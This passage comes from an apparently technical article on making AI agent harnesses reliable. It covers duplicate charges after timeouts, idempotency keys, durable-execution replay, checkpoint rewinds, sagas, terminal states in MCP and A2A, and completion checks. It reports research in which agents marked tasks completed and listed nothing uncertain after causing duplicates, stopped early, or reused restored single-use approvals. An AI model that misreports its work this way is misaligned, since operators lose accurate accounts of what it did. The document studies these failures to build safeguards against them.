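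The comparison favored the procedure, because the baseline prompt told the model to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction in duplicates significant in every setting, but with only 25 runs per condition, two of the six comparisons miss the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622).

A separate test compared the full procedure with a version that checks but never retries. The simpler version had duplicates in about 20% of runs and succeeded in 80%, while the full procedure had duplicates in 28% and succeeded in 72%. The difference may be due to chance, but the test showed no sign that the retry helped.

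Li ran a version of the same procedure on newer models without an instruction to retry blindly, and most of the benefit disappeared, because code that performs a check adds little when the model already does the same check. Exactly-once success went from 79% without the procedure to 78% with it for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and went from 74% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only MAI-Code improved, from 59% to 62%.

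Besides checking before a retry, Li's own guard attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks again once the look-up has had time to update, blocks repeats it can't verify and alerts the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised MAI-Code's exactly-once success from 59% to 76%, but Claude's stayed at 77%.

For GPT-6 Sol, the guard raised the rate of duplicates on late commits from 50% to 71%. With the guard, the model asked the operator in 3% of these runs, down from 12%, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. Like the model's own checks, the guard's look-ups couldn't detect a request that was still on its way. Li attributes the increase in duplicates to the guard's message to the model that it would verify the outcome before any identical retry. This is plausible, but Li tested the guard without its messages only on the two models that the guard helped most, so the experiment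 doesn't isolate the cause for GPT-6 Sol.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) offers separate evidence that a guard's wording affects whether agents retry. Its guard blocked changes based on outdated information in cases where retrying was never safe. When the notice stated only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, agents retried after 48.2% of blocks. When it named the failed condition and included the current data, they retried after 1.6%. Adding current data to the original notice reduced the rate to 26.6%, so much of the improvement came from the data.

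A client-side guard cannot prevent every duplicate. Li also tested a hypothetical guard that tracked every request in transit, which reached 87% exactly-once success with the original contracts. Almost all of the remaining duplicates came from redelivered requests for writes without keys. An ordinary guard combined with keys on every write reached 99%.

### Asking for "exactly once"

Every Limbo task includes a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which may make the agents more careful than they are in normal use. Li removed that sentence for six models and repeated the runs with everything else unchanged.

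| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A look-up settles the matter | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The sentence helped the weaker models most. Without it, their duplicate rate on faults that a look-up can settle rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. The 0.5% rate for lost acknowledgements is therefore probably too optimistic for a user who asks an agent to bill three customers and doesn't mention duplicates.

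Adding more advice had a smaller effect. Five sentences about timeouts, look-ups and keys raised MAI-Code's exactly-once success from 59% to 67% but changed the other three models by at most three points. The tool descriptions mattered more. When Li deleted their statements about how far each look-up lags, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on the same tasks. Without that information, an agent has little reason to doubt an empty result from a slow look-up.

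Agents didn't take extra care with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible writes. The difference could be due to chance, but extra care should have lowered the rate for irreversible writes.

### Reports of success after a duplicate

At the end of each Limbo run, the agent files a report with a status and a list of any operations with uncertain outcomes. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs contained a duplicate. The agent reported 90% of them as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. In its report on the two LinkedIn posts, for example, the agent marked the task as completed.

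After a redelivery, the agent has no reason to suspect a duplicate, so not all of these reports are careless. Li doesn't break the reports down by type of fault, but the duplicate rates suggest that redelivery accounts for nearly half of the 1,279 runs. Even if the agent reported no doubts in any of those runs, it must also have reported none in well over half of the remaining runs, where it had usually seen a timeout or a server error.

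The harness can correct part of this without relying on the model. It records which writes ended in a timeout or a server error, so it can attach that list to the final report. Someone in finance would then see that the charge to B had timed out and could look for a second payment. A redelivered charge wouldn't appear on the list, so someone would have to find it by comparing the payment service's records with the invoices.

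## Resuming after a crash or a reached limit

Suppose the invoice agent stops after charging A and B 100 dollars each. C has paid nothing, and the finance team has received no email. Stopping the run doesn't undo the two charges, because the payment service has already recorded them. The operator can hand over the partial result, resume the run or reverse the charges.

The best choice depends partly on how the run stopped. A step limit takes effect between steps, when every tool call has returned and its result is in the conversation, so the operator knows exactly what the agent has done, apart from any charge that timed out. A crash can happen at any moment, such as while the charge to B is on its way to the payment service. It also erases the conversation if that existed only in the program's memory.

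### Handing over what is finished

A partial result is useful only if the recipient can tell which parts are finished. For the invoices, it should show that A and B have paid, C hasn't, and the email hasn't gone out. The harness can compile this from its record of tool calls, along with the list of uncertain writes. A summary from the model is less dependable, because the agents in Li's experiments usually reported the task as completed even after a duplicate. Writing one also takes a model call, which the limit may not allow.

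A partial result suits some tasks much better than others. If an agent stops after paying two of three invoices, those payments are worth keeping because the invoices don't depend on each other. But a flight without a hotel may be worse than no booking.

After a step limit, the harness can easily resume by loading the conversation, if it was saved, and allowing more steps. To keep the task's total steps limited, either the step count has to carry over or a person has to approve the extra steps.

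### Replaying a log

After a crash, a new process first has to work out how far the old one got. It can load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, but this omits anything that happened after the last save. Durable execution, which workflow engines such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions provide for ordinary programs, loses less because it logs each completed action separately.

Take an ordinary program, with no model in it, that charges A, B and C in order and then emails finance. If the server crashes after the second charge, the engine's log looks like this:

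```
1  charge A, 100 dollars    result: paid
2  charge B, 100 dollars    result: paid
```

The engine starts the program again from its first line. When the program requests the charge for A, the engine finds the first log entry and returns "paid" without contacting the payment service. It does the same for B. There is no entry for C, so the engine sends that charge and logs the answer. Each customer is charged only once, even though the program's early lines ran twice.

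Replay works only if the program requests the same actions in the same order as in the original run. If a developer changes the program during the outage so that it charges C first, it will request a charge for C where the log has one for A. Returning A's "paid" would be a serious mistake. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) explains that engines treat such a mismatch as an error unless the developer has added a version marker. Code that reads the clock or picks a random number can cause the same problem, so the engine has to log those values too.

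### The gap between acting and recording

The payment service and the engine's log are separate systems, so the engine can't update both at the same instant. Suppose it saves the request and an idempotency key, sends the charge to B, and then saves the result. A crash can fall at any of these points:

| When the crash happens | What the log contains | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before the engine saves the request | Nothing about B | B hasn't paid |
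| After it saves the request, before it sends the charge | Request and key, no result | B hasn't paid |
| After the charge, before it saves the result | Request and key, no result | B has paid |
| After it saves the result | Request, key and result | B has paid |

The logs in the middle two rows are identical, although B has paid in only one of them. This is the lost-reply problem again, but this time the engine's own crash caused the loss. The engine handles it the same way, by resending the charge with the saved key. Saving the result before sending the charge wouldn't help, because a crash between the two steps would leave a log that wrongly lists B as paid.

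A durable execution engine can ensure that its log contains one completion for each action, but it can't ensure that an outside service acted only once unless the action is idempotent. Descriptions of these engines can obscure this limit. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), for example, credits Temporal and similar engines with "exactly-once activity completion".

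Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested these four crash points with a prototype that writes to a local database. They stopped it 50 times at each point and found no duplicates. But in all 100 trials where the crash came before the write, the write never happened, so something still had to detect the missing write and finish the work. These were small tests of a single process, and the researchers don't claim the same protection for a system spread over several machines.

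If the service accepts no key, the safest response to an unfinished entry is often to ask a person. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that follows this rule. After a crash, the system automatically cancels any task that hadn't started executing. It sends a task interrupted during execution to manual review because it can't prove how far the task got. It also doesn't resend a dispatched message without evidence that the first attempt failed.

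### What agent frameworks repeat

Agent frameworks differ in what they run again after a pause or a crash. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, compared the documentation of three frameworks with their behaviour in scripted tests that involved no model:

| Framework | What the documentation promises | What Khan measured |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Restoring a checkpoint doesn't re-run completed work | It re-ran completed methods that had side effects |
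| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | A step runs again when the input it was waiting for arrives | It did so |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed tasks return their saved results | No repeats after a pause, but repeats after a forced kill |

The LlamaIndex rule matters most when an agent waits for a person's approval. Suppose one step of a workflow charges B and then asks a manager to approve the charge to C. When the manager answers, LlamaIndex reruns the step from the beginning and charges B again. According to its documentation, as quoted by Khan, developers should wait early in the step and make earlier work "safe to re-execute". The developer can move the charge to B into a separate step that finishes before the wait, or make it idempotent with an idempotency key. The key is safer, because LlamaIndex also restarts any step that was in progress when the state was saved.

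In LangGraph, a developer can wrap an action in a "task", whose result the framework saves and returns on resuming. Code outside a task depends on checkpoints, which LangGraph takes once per super-step. If a single node charges all three customers in plain code and crashes after B, the latest checkpoint predates the first charge, so the node starts again with A. Even tasks weren't fully safe in Khan's tests, because after the operating system killed the process, LangGraph re-ran work it had already saved.

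A single approval can also take effect more than once. Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at the same time, as might happen if a manager double-clicks "approve" and two servers each receive a click. In 36 of 40 configurations, every process carried out the approved action. A longer action left more time for a second process to start it too. An optional fix marks the approval as used in the shared database before any code runs. In ten repetitions with this fix, only one process went ahead each time.

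A manager may also go back to a saved approval point and answer differently. LangGraph 1.2.9 stored the second answer but never used it, so a changed decision could have no effect. Khan found this behaviour in all five LangGraph releases tested. The tests show that these failures can occur, but don't measure how often they do in practice. Khan hasn't yet published the test code.

### When the model writes the request again

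The model chooses an agent's actions during the run, so no fixed program lists them in advance. *LogAct* (2026) argues that this breaks durable execution's assumption that the control flow and the method of undoing each action are known beforehand. Logging the model's replies along with the tool results answers the objection about control flow. The agent loop is itself a short, fixed program, and only the model and the tools are unpredictable, so the harness can use the log to replay the loop like any other program.

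*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that works this way. It makes each model call once, saves the reply, and uses the saved reply during replay. For the invoice agent, the loop might look like this:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    if the log has reply n: use it
    otherwise: call the model and save its answer as reply n
    if the reply contains no tool call: stop
    for each tool call in the reply:
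        if the log has its result: use it
        otherwise:
            if the log has no key for this call: create one and save it
            carry out the call with the saved key
            save the result
    append the reply and the results to the conversation
```

The harness must save the model's reply before it carries out any tool call, and save the key before it contacts the service. If it saved everything at the end of the step, a crash between B's payment and the save would lose both the request and the key. The new process would call the model again, and the model might charge C first, put both charges in one reply or describe B's payment in new words. The payment service couldn't recognise the repeat of B's payment, because it would arrive as a new request with a new key.

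Logging the replies also saves money. After a crash at step 90, the harness can rebuild the conversation without repeating the first 89 model calls. A developer can switch to a newer model before resuming, since the new model only has to continue from the saved conversation.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without such a log. The researchers used the Claude Code harness with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and a simulated bank that rejects a second transfer with the same reference. The model made up a random reference for each transfer. After a transfer had gone through, the researchers restored the agent to a checkpoint just before it. In all ten trials, the agent sent the money again with a new reference, and the bank accepted the second transfer. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates.

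The result is hardly surprising, because the restored agent had no memory of the first transfer and no reason to reuse its reference. Zheng and colleagues note that even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible, hardware rounding differences can change the text. The experiment did not include the most informative comparison, a restore with the reference saved outside the checkpoint. The saved reference should then work as an idempotency key and prevent the duplicate, provided the harness attaches it to the repeated transfer.

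Zheng and colleagues also reviewed public reports from twelve agent frameworks and coding tools, and found complaints about repeated tool calls or similar side effects for all of them. LangGraph users reported that tools ran again on resuming, and CrewAI users reported that emails were sent twice. Most of these are individual complaints, so they can't be used to compare the frameworks.

### Going back on purpose

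If the agent charged B the wrong amount because it misread an invoice, replaying the saved replies would repeat the mistake. An operator who wants a different result therefore rewinds the conversation to a point before the error and lets the model choose again. But the conversation then no longer includes the charge, although B has paid.

The record of outside actions must therefore be kept when the conversation is restored to an earlier point. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a proposed operating layer for agents, restoring a checkpoint preserves this record. The harness can then show the model that B has already paid the wrong amount, and the model can request a refund or a correction instead of a new charge.

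Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also restore permissions it has already used. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent a single-use approval, let it use the approval, and then restored it to a moment before the use, which put the approval back in the agent's state. A service that checked only the signature accepted the approval again in both trials, but a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it. When Agent libOS starts a new branch from a checkpoint, it removes permissions that have expired or that allow only a limited number of uses.

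Zheng and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a guard that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the new request means the same thing as a logged one, the guard would return the old response, and if they differ, it would block the new request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. The second model could misjudge whether two requests match, particularly when two invoices for B have the same amount. A stored key for each intended action therefore seems more reliable wherever the harness can list those actions.

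Work done after the restore point can also make a rewind invalid. *DART* (2026) distinguishes a restore that the software can carry out from one that still makes sense. If finance has already closed the month's accounts using B's payment, the harness can restore the agent to the moment before the charge, but the closed accounts will still include the payment.

### Refunds and other compensation

To reverse completed actions, the agent or harness can carry out compensating actions, such as a refund for a charge or a cancellation for a booking. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to organise them, called a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to language-model agents. Each action T₁, T₂, ..., Tₙ has a compensation C₁, C₂, ..., Cₙ. If action Tⱼ fails, the system compensates the earlier ones in reverse order:

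T₁, T₂, ..., Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, ..., C₂, C₁.

Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to get a train ticket. It cancels the bookings in reverse order, the hotel first and then the flight, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. For example, the hotel dates may come from the flight.

The formula applies only if Tⱼ definitely failed. If the train booking timed out, it may have gone through or may still go through later, and compensating would then leave the customer with a train ticket but no flight or hotel. Before it starts compensating, the harness has to make sure that the booking has either succeeded or can no longer succeed.

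A compensation doesn't restore the original state. A refunded customer has still seen money leave the account, and a cancelled flight may cost a fee. The refund is itself a side effect that can fail or time out, so it needs its own idempotency key and log entry. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail in one test, and 43 of 600 transactions left some effects unreversed. Atomix flagged all 43 correctly. With the flags switched off in a similar test, it reported 36 incomplete reversals as clean.

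No compensating action fully undoes an email. If the invoice agent emails finance that all three customers have paid and C's payment then fails, the agent can send a correction, but someone may already have acted on the first message. The agent should therefore send the email last, after the harness has confirmed the payments.

A saga's compensation steps suit bookings that are useful only together. A and B owed their money whether or not C pays, so if the invoice agent refunded them, it would only have to collect the money again. It should instead resume with C, or report the partial result if C can't pay.

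### Systems that hold actions back

Some recent systems treat an agent's task as a transaction, a group of actions that should take effect together or not at all. Databases have long offered transactions for their own data, but an agent also acts on outside services, so these systems try to delay irreversible actions.

Evidence that this works is uneven. Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on only four planning problems and didn't measure how often real actions went wrong. They claim that only SagaLLM correctly handled a problem in which an accident delays a group's drive to a wedding, yet their results include a feasible schedule from OpenAI's o1. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) report a 10.6% improvement over other agents on data-analysis tasks, but this figure doesn't show whether their system prevents duplicate or half-finished actions. The tests of Atomix and Cordon are more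 informative about recovery.

Atomix sorts actions by whether they can be undone. It carries out reversible actions immediately and uses compensating actions to undo them if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible actions until the transaction commits, which makes the whole group of actions final. If the invoice agent requested the email to finance, Atomix would queue the email and return a notice that it was queued. It would send the email only after the charges had succeeded, and would remove it from the queue if the transaction failed.

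Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with emails that should never go out because the transaction later fails. They used five causes of failure, such as a timeout or a veto by a final check, with 100 trials each. They compared Atomix with their own simplified versions of older methods:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
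| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

The test shows which causes each method can't handle, but not how often each method would fail in practice. Saga compensation sent the invalid email in every trial for four of the five causes and in none for the fifth, so its 80% failure rate follows from the choice of causes. Every method delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't achieve its result by blocking every email.

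Two of the older methods also sent no invalid emails. One of them gives each tool separate operations to reserve, confirm and cancel. It needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix, so the advantage of Atomix here is mainly convenience. Atomix depends on developers labelling every tool correctly, as the last row of the table shows.

A second experiment measured whether agents still finished their work. GPT-4.1, an older model, handled 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop while 30% of its tool calls went wrong. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other unwanted changes. With checkpoint and replay it completed 53%, one task fewer, and with the other six methods at most 7%. Replay therefore worked about as well as a full transaction for completing tasks, but it did much worse when several agents changed the same orders and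 then sent confirmations that they couldn't take back. In that test, at the same fault rate, 65% of runs with Atomix were free of errors, compared with 25% with checkpoint and replay.

Cordon holds back even more, applying file changes to a separate copy of the workspace and putting outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is complete, it checks everything together, then either makes the changes final or discards them. Most of the evaluation concerns security, but Chen and colleagues also ran 15 recovery trials based on five scripted failures. In each trial, the agent took a bad step, the system reversed it, and a script checked whether the task could continue.

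The task could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon, but in none with Git's ordinary restore command. That command ignores files Git doesn't track, and typically left 73 differences in the files. Adding a Git command that deletes untracked files allowed the task to continue in 12 of 15 trials, and the remaining failures involved changed file permissions. These results matter because coding agents often rely on Git to undo mistakes, but the trials covered only local files and didn't test reversing actions such as a payment.

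Neither system can make two outside actions take effect together. Suppose the invoice agent has queued one email for finance and another for the auditor, to be sent once the charges succeed. Atomix has to send them one after the other. If the first goes out and the auditor's mail server then rejects the second, Atomix can't recall the first. It retries the second a few times, and if that fails, it stops and records which action took effect and which failed, so that a person can finish the job.

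## Terminal states and checking that the task is done

A run can end before its task is finished, for example with one email delivered and another rejected. If the harness records only that the run ended, nobody will know that the second email still needs to be sent. The harness needs several terminal states and a rule for choosing between them.

### A state machine for the invoice agent

A state machine has a finite set of states S, a starting state, and a set of permitted moves T ⊆ S × S, where a pair (s, t) in T means that the machine may move from s to t. A state s is terminal if no pair in T begins with s, so a run that enters s can't leave it.

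The invoice agent could have four working states and four terminal ones. It starts in Charging, and each move has a condition:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Checking | The model has requested a charge for every unpaid invoice |
| Checking | Charging | A charge is missing and it is safe to retry |
| Checking | On hold | The outcome of a charge is still unknown |
| On hold | Checking | A person has found out what happened |
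| Checking | Emailing | Each invoice has exactly one charge of the right amount |
| Emailing | Succeeded | Each invoice still has exactly one charge, and finance has exactly one email |
| Any working state | Failed | An error that a retry can't fix, or no progress |
| Any working state | Cancelled | The operator cancels the run |
| Any working state | Out of budget | The run reaches its step limit or spending limit |

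If the bank declines C's card, the run can't reach Emailing, so finance never gets the false message that three customers have paid. This works only if the harness refuses to send the email in any other state. A developer could instead describe the table in the prompt, which is less work but relies on the model to follow it.

Defining terminal states doesn't guarantee that a run reaches one. Without the "Out of budget" row, a run could move between Charging and Checking forever. The On hold state needs its own deadline because waiting for a person uses no steps and costs nothing.

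The condition for Succeeded repeats the check on the charges because the result may have changed since the first check. If B's first request was only delayed, and the harness retried it without an idempotency key, the second charge may appear while the agent is writing the email.

### Three meanings of "done"

When someone says that an agent is done, they may mean that the model has said so, that the loop has ended, or that the task's postcondition holds. For the invoices, let n_A, n_B and n_C be the number of successful charges of the right amount for each invoice, and m the number of emails to finance. The postcondition is true if and only if

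n_A = n_B = n_C = 1 and m = 1.

The three can come apart in several ways:

| Model says it is done | Loop has ended | Postcondition holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The ordinary successful run |
| Yes | Yes | No | The bank declines C's card, and the model reports three payments |
| No | Yes | Yes | The run reaches a limit of four steps just after the email |
| No | No | Yes | Everything is finished, but the model keeps checking the payments |
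| Yes | No | No | The harness rejects the model's claim and sends it back to work |

The postcondition has to cover the whole task, which is easy to get wrong. The customer task that Mansoor and colleagues used calls for exactly one welcome message, but the postcondition they print for it requires only that the status is active and that an activation time exists. A harness that used this formula as its test for success would accept a run that sent no message, or five. Mansoor and colleagues counted duplicate messages separately, and their code may check more than the printed formula.

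### Why a run stopped

A run needs at least five terminal states: the harness has verified the goal, or the run has reached its step limit, used up its budget, stopped making progress, or met an error it can't recover from.

Only the first of these describes the state of the invoices. A step limit or a budget measures what the run has used, and the agent could reach either with zero to three customers charged. A stagnation detector compares recent steps with each other, so it can also flag an agent that has finished and keeps rechecking its work. An unrecoverable error may come after the work is complete, for instance if the company's access to the model expires just before the closing message.

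The other four exits don't prove that the task failed, either. Before recording one of them, the harness should run the goal check once more if it can still reach the services, so that a run that completes the task on its last permitted step counts as a success.

Unsuccessful exits need separate names because the operator has to respond differently to each. A run that used up its budget while still making progress may only need more steps. A stuck agent would probably waste extra steps, so it needs new instructions or another model. After C's bank declines the card, someone has to ask C for a different one. A cancelled run should stay cancelled, but a scheduler that restarts every unsuccessful run would override the operator's decision. Since the table maps both stuck runs and fatal errors to Failed, the harness should save the reason along with the state.

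If "Out of budget" is a terminal state, resuming the work means starting a new run, and the old run's record still shows that it reached its limit.

### Terminal states in agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A) both define terminal states for work that one program hands to another. A2A, which Google published in April 2025, lets agents from different developers delegate work to each other. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the current version, which the project froze in March 2026.

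In the Model Context Protocol, a slow tool can return a "task" immediately, and the client then asks for its status until the work ends. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced these tasks as an experiment, and Model Context Protocol (2026) moved them into an extension in July. The two protocols use similar states:

| | Model Context Protocol | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Active | working | submitted, working |
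| Waiting for the client | input_required | input required, authentication required |
| Terminal | completed, failed, cancelled | completed, failed, canceled, rejected |

A2A also has a ninth state, "unspecified", which is only a technical placeholder.

A finished task can't restart in A2A. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, sending a message to a finished task returns an `UnsupportedOperationError`, and trying to cancel one returns a `TaskNotCancelableError`. The 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol has three terminal statuses and likewise forbids any move out of them. The documentation for the protocol's C# SDK marks the same three as terminal in the new extension.

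If finance later wants the email reworded, an A2A client starts a new task instead of restarting the finished one. The new task uses the same `contextId`, an identifier that groups related tasks, and can refer to the old one. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* gives three reasons for this rule: clients can rely on a finished task not changing, each output belongs to one request, and developers never have to decide whether to restart a task or create a new one.

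Under the rule, however, a per-task step limit would not stop two agents from sending each other refinements indefinitely, since every task could end properly and every new task would start its count at zero. A cap on the number of tasks or total steps per `contextId` would stop them.

### When "completed" includes an error

The Model Context Protocol changed the meaning of "completed" in July. A tool can mark its result as an error with the `isError` field. Such a result put the task into "failed" in the 2025 version, but the task counts as "completed" in the new one (Vaswani, 2026, *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*). Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* reserves "failed" for errors in JSON-RPC, the protocol's message format, to keep them separate from all other errors.

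If a charging tool returns the bank's refusal of C's card as an error, the task fails under the old rules but completes with `isError` set to true under the new ones. An updated client that still checks only the status will record the refused payment as a success.

Neither protocol has a status for an exhausted budget. A tool that runs an agent and hits a step limit would normally return an error result, so in the Model Context Protocol the cut-off run would also appear as "completed". The client has to read the result to find out more.

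A "cancelled" status can also be misleading. In the 2025 version, a server had to mark the task as cancelled before it answered the request to cancel, and the status stayed that way even if the work finished. A cancelled task could therefore have charged B. In the new version, the server must acknowledge the request but need not stop the work, and the task may still end as completed. A client may delete its records as soon as it has asked to cancel, but then it would never learn about B's payment. For anything involving money, the client should keep checking the task's status until the task ends and then look up the charge.

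A2A can also notify a client by sending a message to the client's server when a task changes state. Ghumare advises clients to expect duplicate messages. If the client emails finance each time it receives "completed", finance may get two emails about one task. The client can avoid this by sending at most one email per task identifier.

### A check when the model tries to stop

A completion check runs when the model replies without a tool call, and decides whether to accept the ending:

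```
rejections = 0
while steps_left > 0:
    steps_left = steps_left - 1
    reply = model(conversation)
    append reply to conversation
    if reply contains tool calls:
        carry them out and append the results
    else:
        run the completion check
        if it passes: stop and report "succeeded"
        rejections = rejections + 1
        if rejections = 3: stop and report "check failed"
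        append the reason for the rejection to conversation
stop and report "limit reached"
```

A coding agent might report that it has fixed a rounding error. The harness runs the tests, finds that two fail, and adds their output to the conversation, so the model has specific errors to work on. The model edits the code again, and if the tests pass the next time it tries to stop, the run ends.

In Claude Code, a developer can write such a check as a Stop hook, a script that the harness runs when Claude is about to finish. Users can also set a condition in plain language with the `/goal` command. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small model checks the condition after each turn, and Claude continues if it isn't yet met. The goal clears when the condition is met, when the model judges it impossible, or when a turn fails on an error the user has to fix.

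Daily Dose of DS's *Claude Code's /goal Command* explains that this second model judges by reading the conversation. The model could catch the false report about C, since the conversation includes the bank's refusal, but not a redelivered charge to B, which leaves no trace there. A script that queries the payment service could catch both.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends criteria that don't depend on judgement, such as the number of tests passed. One reason to prefer them is that a fallible judge can make a new mistake on every attempt. If it wrongly accepts unfinished work 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 27% for three attempts and 65% for ten. A script that compares the number of charges with the number of invoices avoids this problem because it always gives the same answer for the same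 data.

### How the check can loop for ever

With a completion check, the loop no longer ends just because the model stops working. If a test depends on a server that is down, no edit to the code will make it pass. The model outputs a message that it can do nothing more, the check fails, the harness prompts the model again, and the model outputs the same message. Without a limit, this continues until someone notices.

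This loop repeats whenever the check fails, so it needs either a limit on the number of checks or a step limit that covers all the attempts. With a shared limit of 25 steps, the code above can't exceed 25 steps however often the check fails.

Claude Code gives a Stop hook the field `stop_hook_active`, which is true if Claude is already continuing because an earlier attempt to stop was rejected. Anthropic tells developers to check this field, or the record of the conversation, to keep Claude Code from running indefinitely. codingwithroby points out in *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You* that a script that ignores the field and always rejects will produce an endless loop.

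Anthropic's sample script, which codingwithroby reproduces, lets Claude stop whenever the `stop_hook_active` field is true. This prevents an endless loop, but the hook can reject only one attempt to stop, so Claude can finish on its second attempt with the tests still failing. One version of OpenAI's Codex had a similar rule built in. The code change *stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics* contains a warning that Codex is ignoring a second block in the same turn. In either case, the harness has to record that the check was still failing, or the run will look like a success.

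The `/goal` exit for impossible goals helps, but it isn't an effective limit because it depends on a model's judgement. The models that Lin and colleagues tested usually still rated their task feasible late in runs that went on to fail. *Loop engineering* suggests adding an explicit cap to the goal, such as "stop after 5 tries".

A rejection can also cause damage. If the list of charges lags and the check reports that B hasn't paid, the model is likely to charge B again. The check should therefore be able to return "unknown", like the verifier for uncertain writes, and the harness should then wait or ask a person instead of sending the model back. Telling the model that B's payment needs investigating is also safer than telling it that the payment is missing.

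### Stopping too early and too late

Researchers have known for some time that agents can stop too early or fail to recognise when to stop. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists both among 14 types of failure in multi-agent systems, along with missing and incorrect verification. The models studied are now out of date, so the list is more useful for naming failures than for estimating how common each one is today.

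In *AgentTime*, Claude Fable 5.1 tended to stop before the requested time was up. This is the clearest recent evidence of early stopping, but it doesn't show how often agents leave tasks incomplete, because the model may have finished the work by then. The false reports of completion in Li's experiments are more relevant, although the work in those runs was overdone rather than unfinished.

Developers describe early stopping as a common problem. *Loop engineering* presents `/goal` as a way to keep Claude from deciding for itself what is "good enough" and ending early. Daily Dose of DS writes that during a migration of 200 files, the user may have to type "keep going" every few minutes for an hour. Codingwithroby's hook is meant for an agent that declares success too soon. These accounts explain why the checks exist, but they can't show how often agents stop early, because developers are more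 likely to write about runs that went wrong.

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* reports the opposite failure, in which agents without a running count tended to explore until they ran out of commands. A check that runs only when the model stops doesn't help here, because the model never stops on its own.

The harness can also run the check while the agent is working. If the tests pass after the 12th of 25 steps, it can save that version of the code and end the run, or let the agent continue and return to the saved version if a later edit breaks something. This suits checks that take little time and compute and have no side effects. Ending the run early would be a mistake if the tests cover only part of the task, since the agent may have fixed the bug but not yet written the documentation.

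### A half-finished batch

With 300 invoices instead of three, a run might end with 297 customers charged, two cards declined and one charge with an unknown outcome. A check that tests only whether the batch exists, or whether the last charge succeeded, would still pass.

The harness can handle this by giving each invoice its own state machine, with states such as unpaid, pending, paid, refused and unknown. It can then work out the state of the whole run from the 300 invoice states, and the record shows which three invoices need attention. This run isn't a success, and it can't end as an ordinary failure until someone has resolved the unknown charge.

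If the company considers two declined cards out of 300 normal, the goal should be that every invoice is either paid or definitely refused, and that the email lists both groups correctly. Under this goal, the original run with three customers could also succeed after C's refusal, as long as the email reported it. The developer has to choose the goal before the run, because an agent that can redefine success afterwards can count any result as a success.

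### A stale read

An out-of-date list of charges can also make the check pass when it should fail. If an accountant has just refunded B but the list still shows the charge as successful, the check passes and the run enters Succeeded, although B's invoice is unpaid again.

If a coding agent passes the tests, makes one last edit and stops, a check that reads the saved test report will pass even if that edit broke something. The harness should run the tests itself on the final version, or at least confirm that the report belongs to that version by comparing a hash of the files stored with the report to a hash of the final files.

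Even with up-to-date data, a condition may be true now and false a minute later. Computer scientists call a condition stable if it stays true once it has become true. "B has been charged at least once" is stable, since even a refund doesn't remove the original charge from the history, but "B has been charged exactly once" isn't stable while another request might still be on its way. In Li's late-commit fault, a check 30 seconds after the original request could find only the agent's second charge, and the first would arrive a minute later.

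For this reason, the harness shouldn't enter Succeeded while a write without an idempotency key might still take effect. If the service guarantees a maximum delay, the harness can wait that long first. Otherwise, either the harness has to put the run on hold for a person to review, or Succeeded describes only the moment of the check.

### A task with no testable end

No code can check whether an agent has found everything relevant about a supplier, because there is always another document to read and the agent can't detect what it has missed. If the Succeeded state required a complete answer, no run could reach it, and every run would end at a limit and count as unsuccessful.

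A developer can replace the goal with conditions that code can test. For example, the report might have to answer 12 listed questions, with two working links for each. These conditions catch missing parts, but a poor report can still satisfy them. The harness could also stop the search after ten results in a row add no new facts, but an agent that searches badly will then stop early.

"Ready for review" would be a more accurate name for the ending. The agent has produced a report that meets the minimum conditions, and a person decides whether it is good enough. Similarly, in A2A the agent completes the task and the client decides whether the result is acceptable. A client that rejects the report starts a new task, so the number of revisions needs a cap. For this kind of work, using up the budget is a normal way to finish, and the operator should set the budget based on what another hour of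 research is worth.

### A test suite the agent can edit

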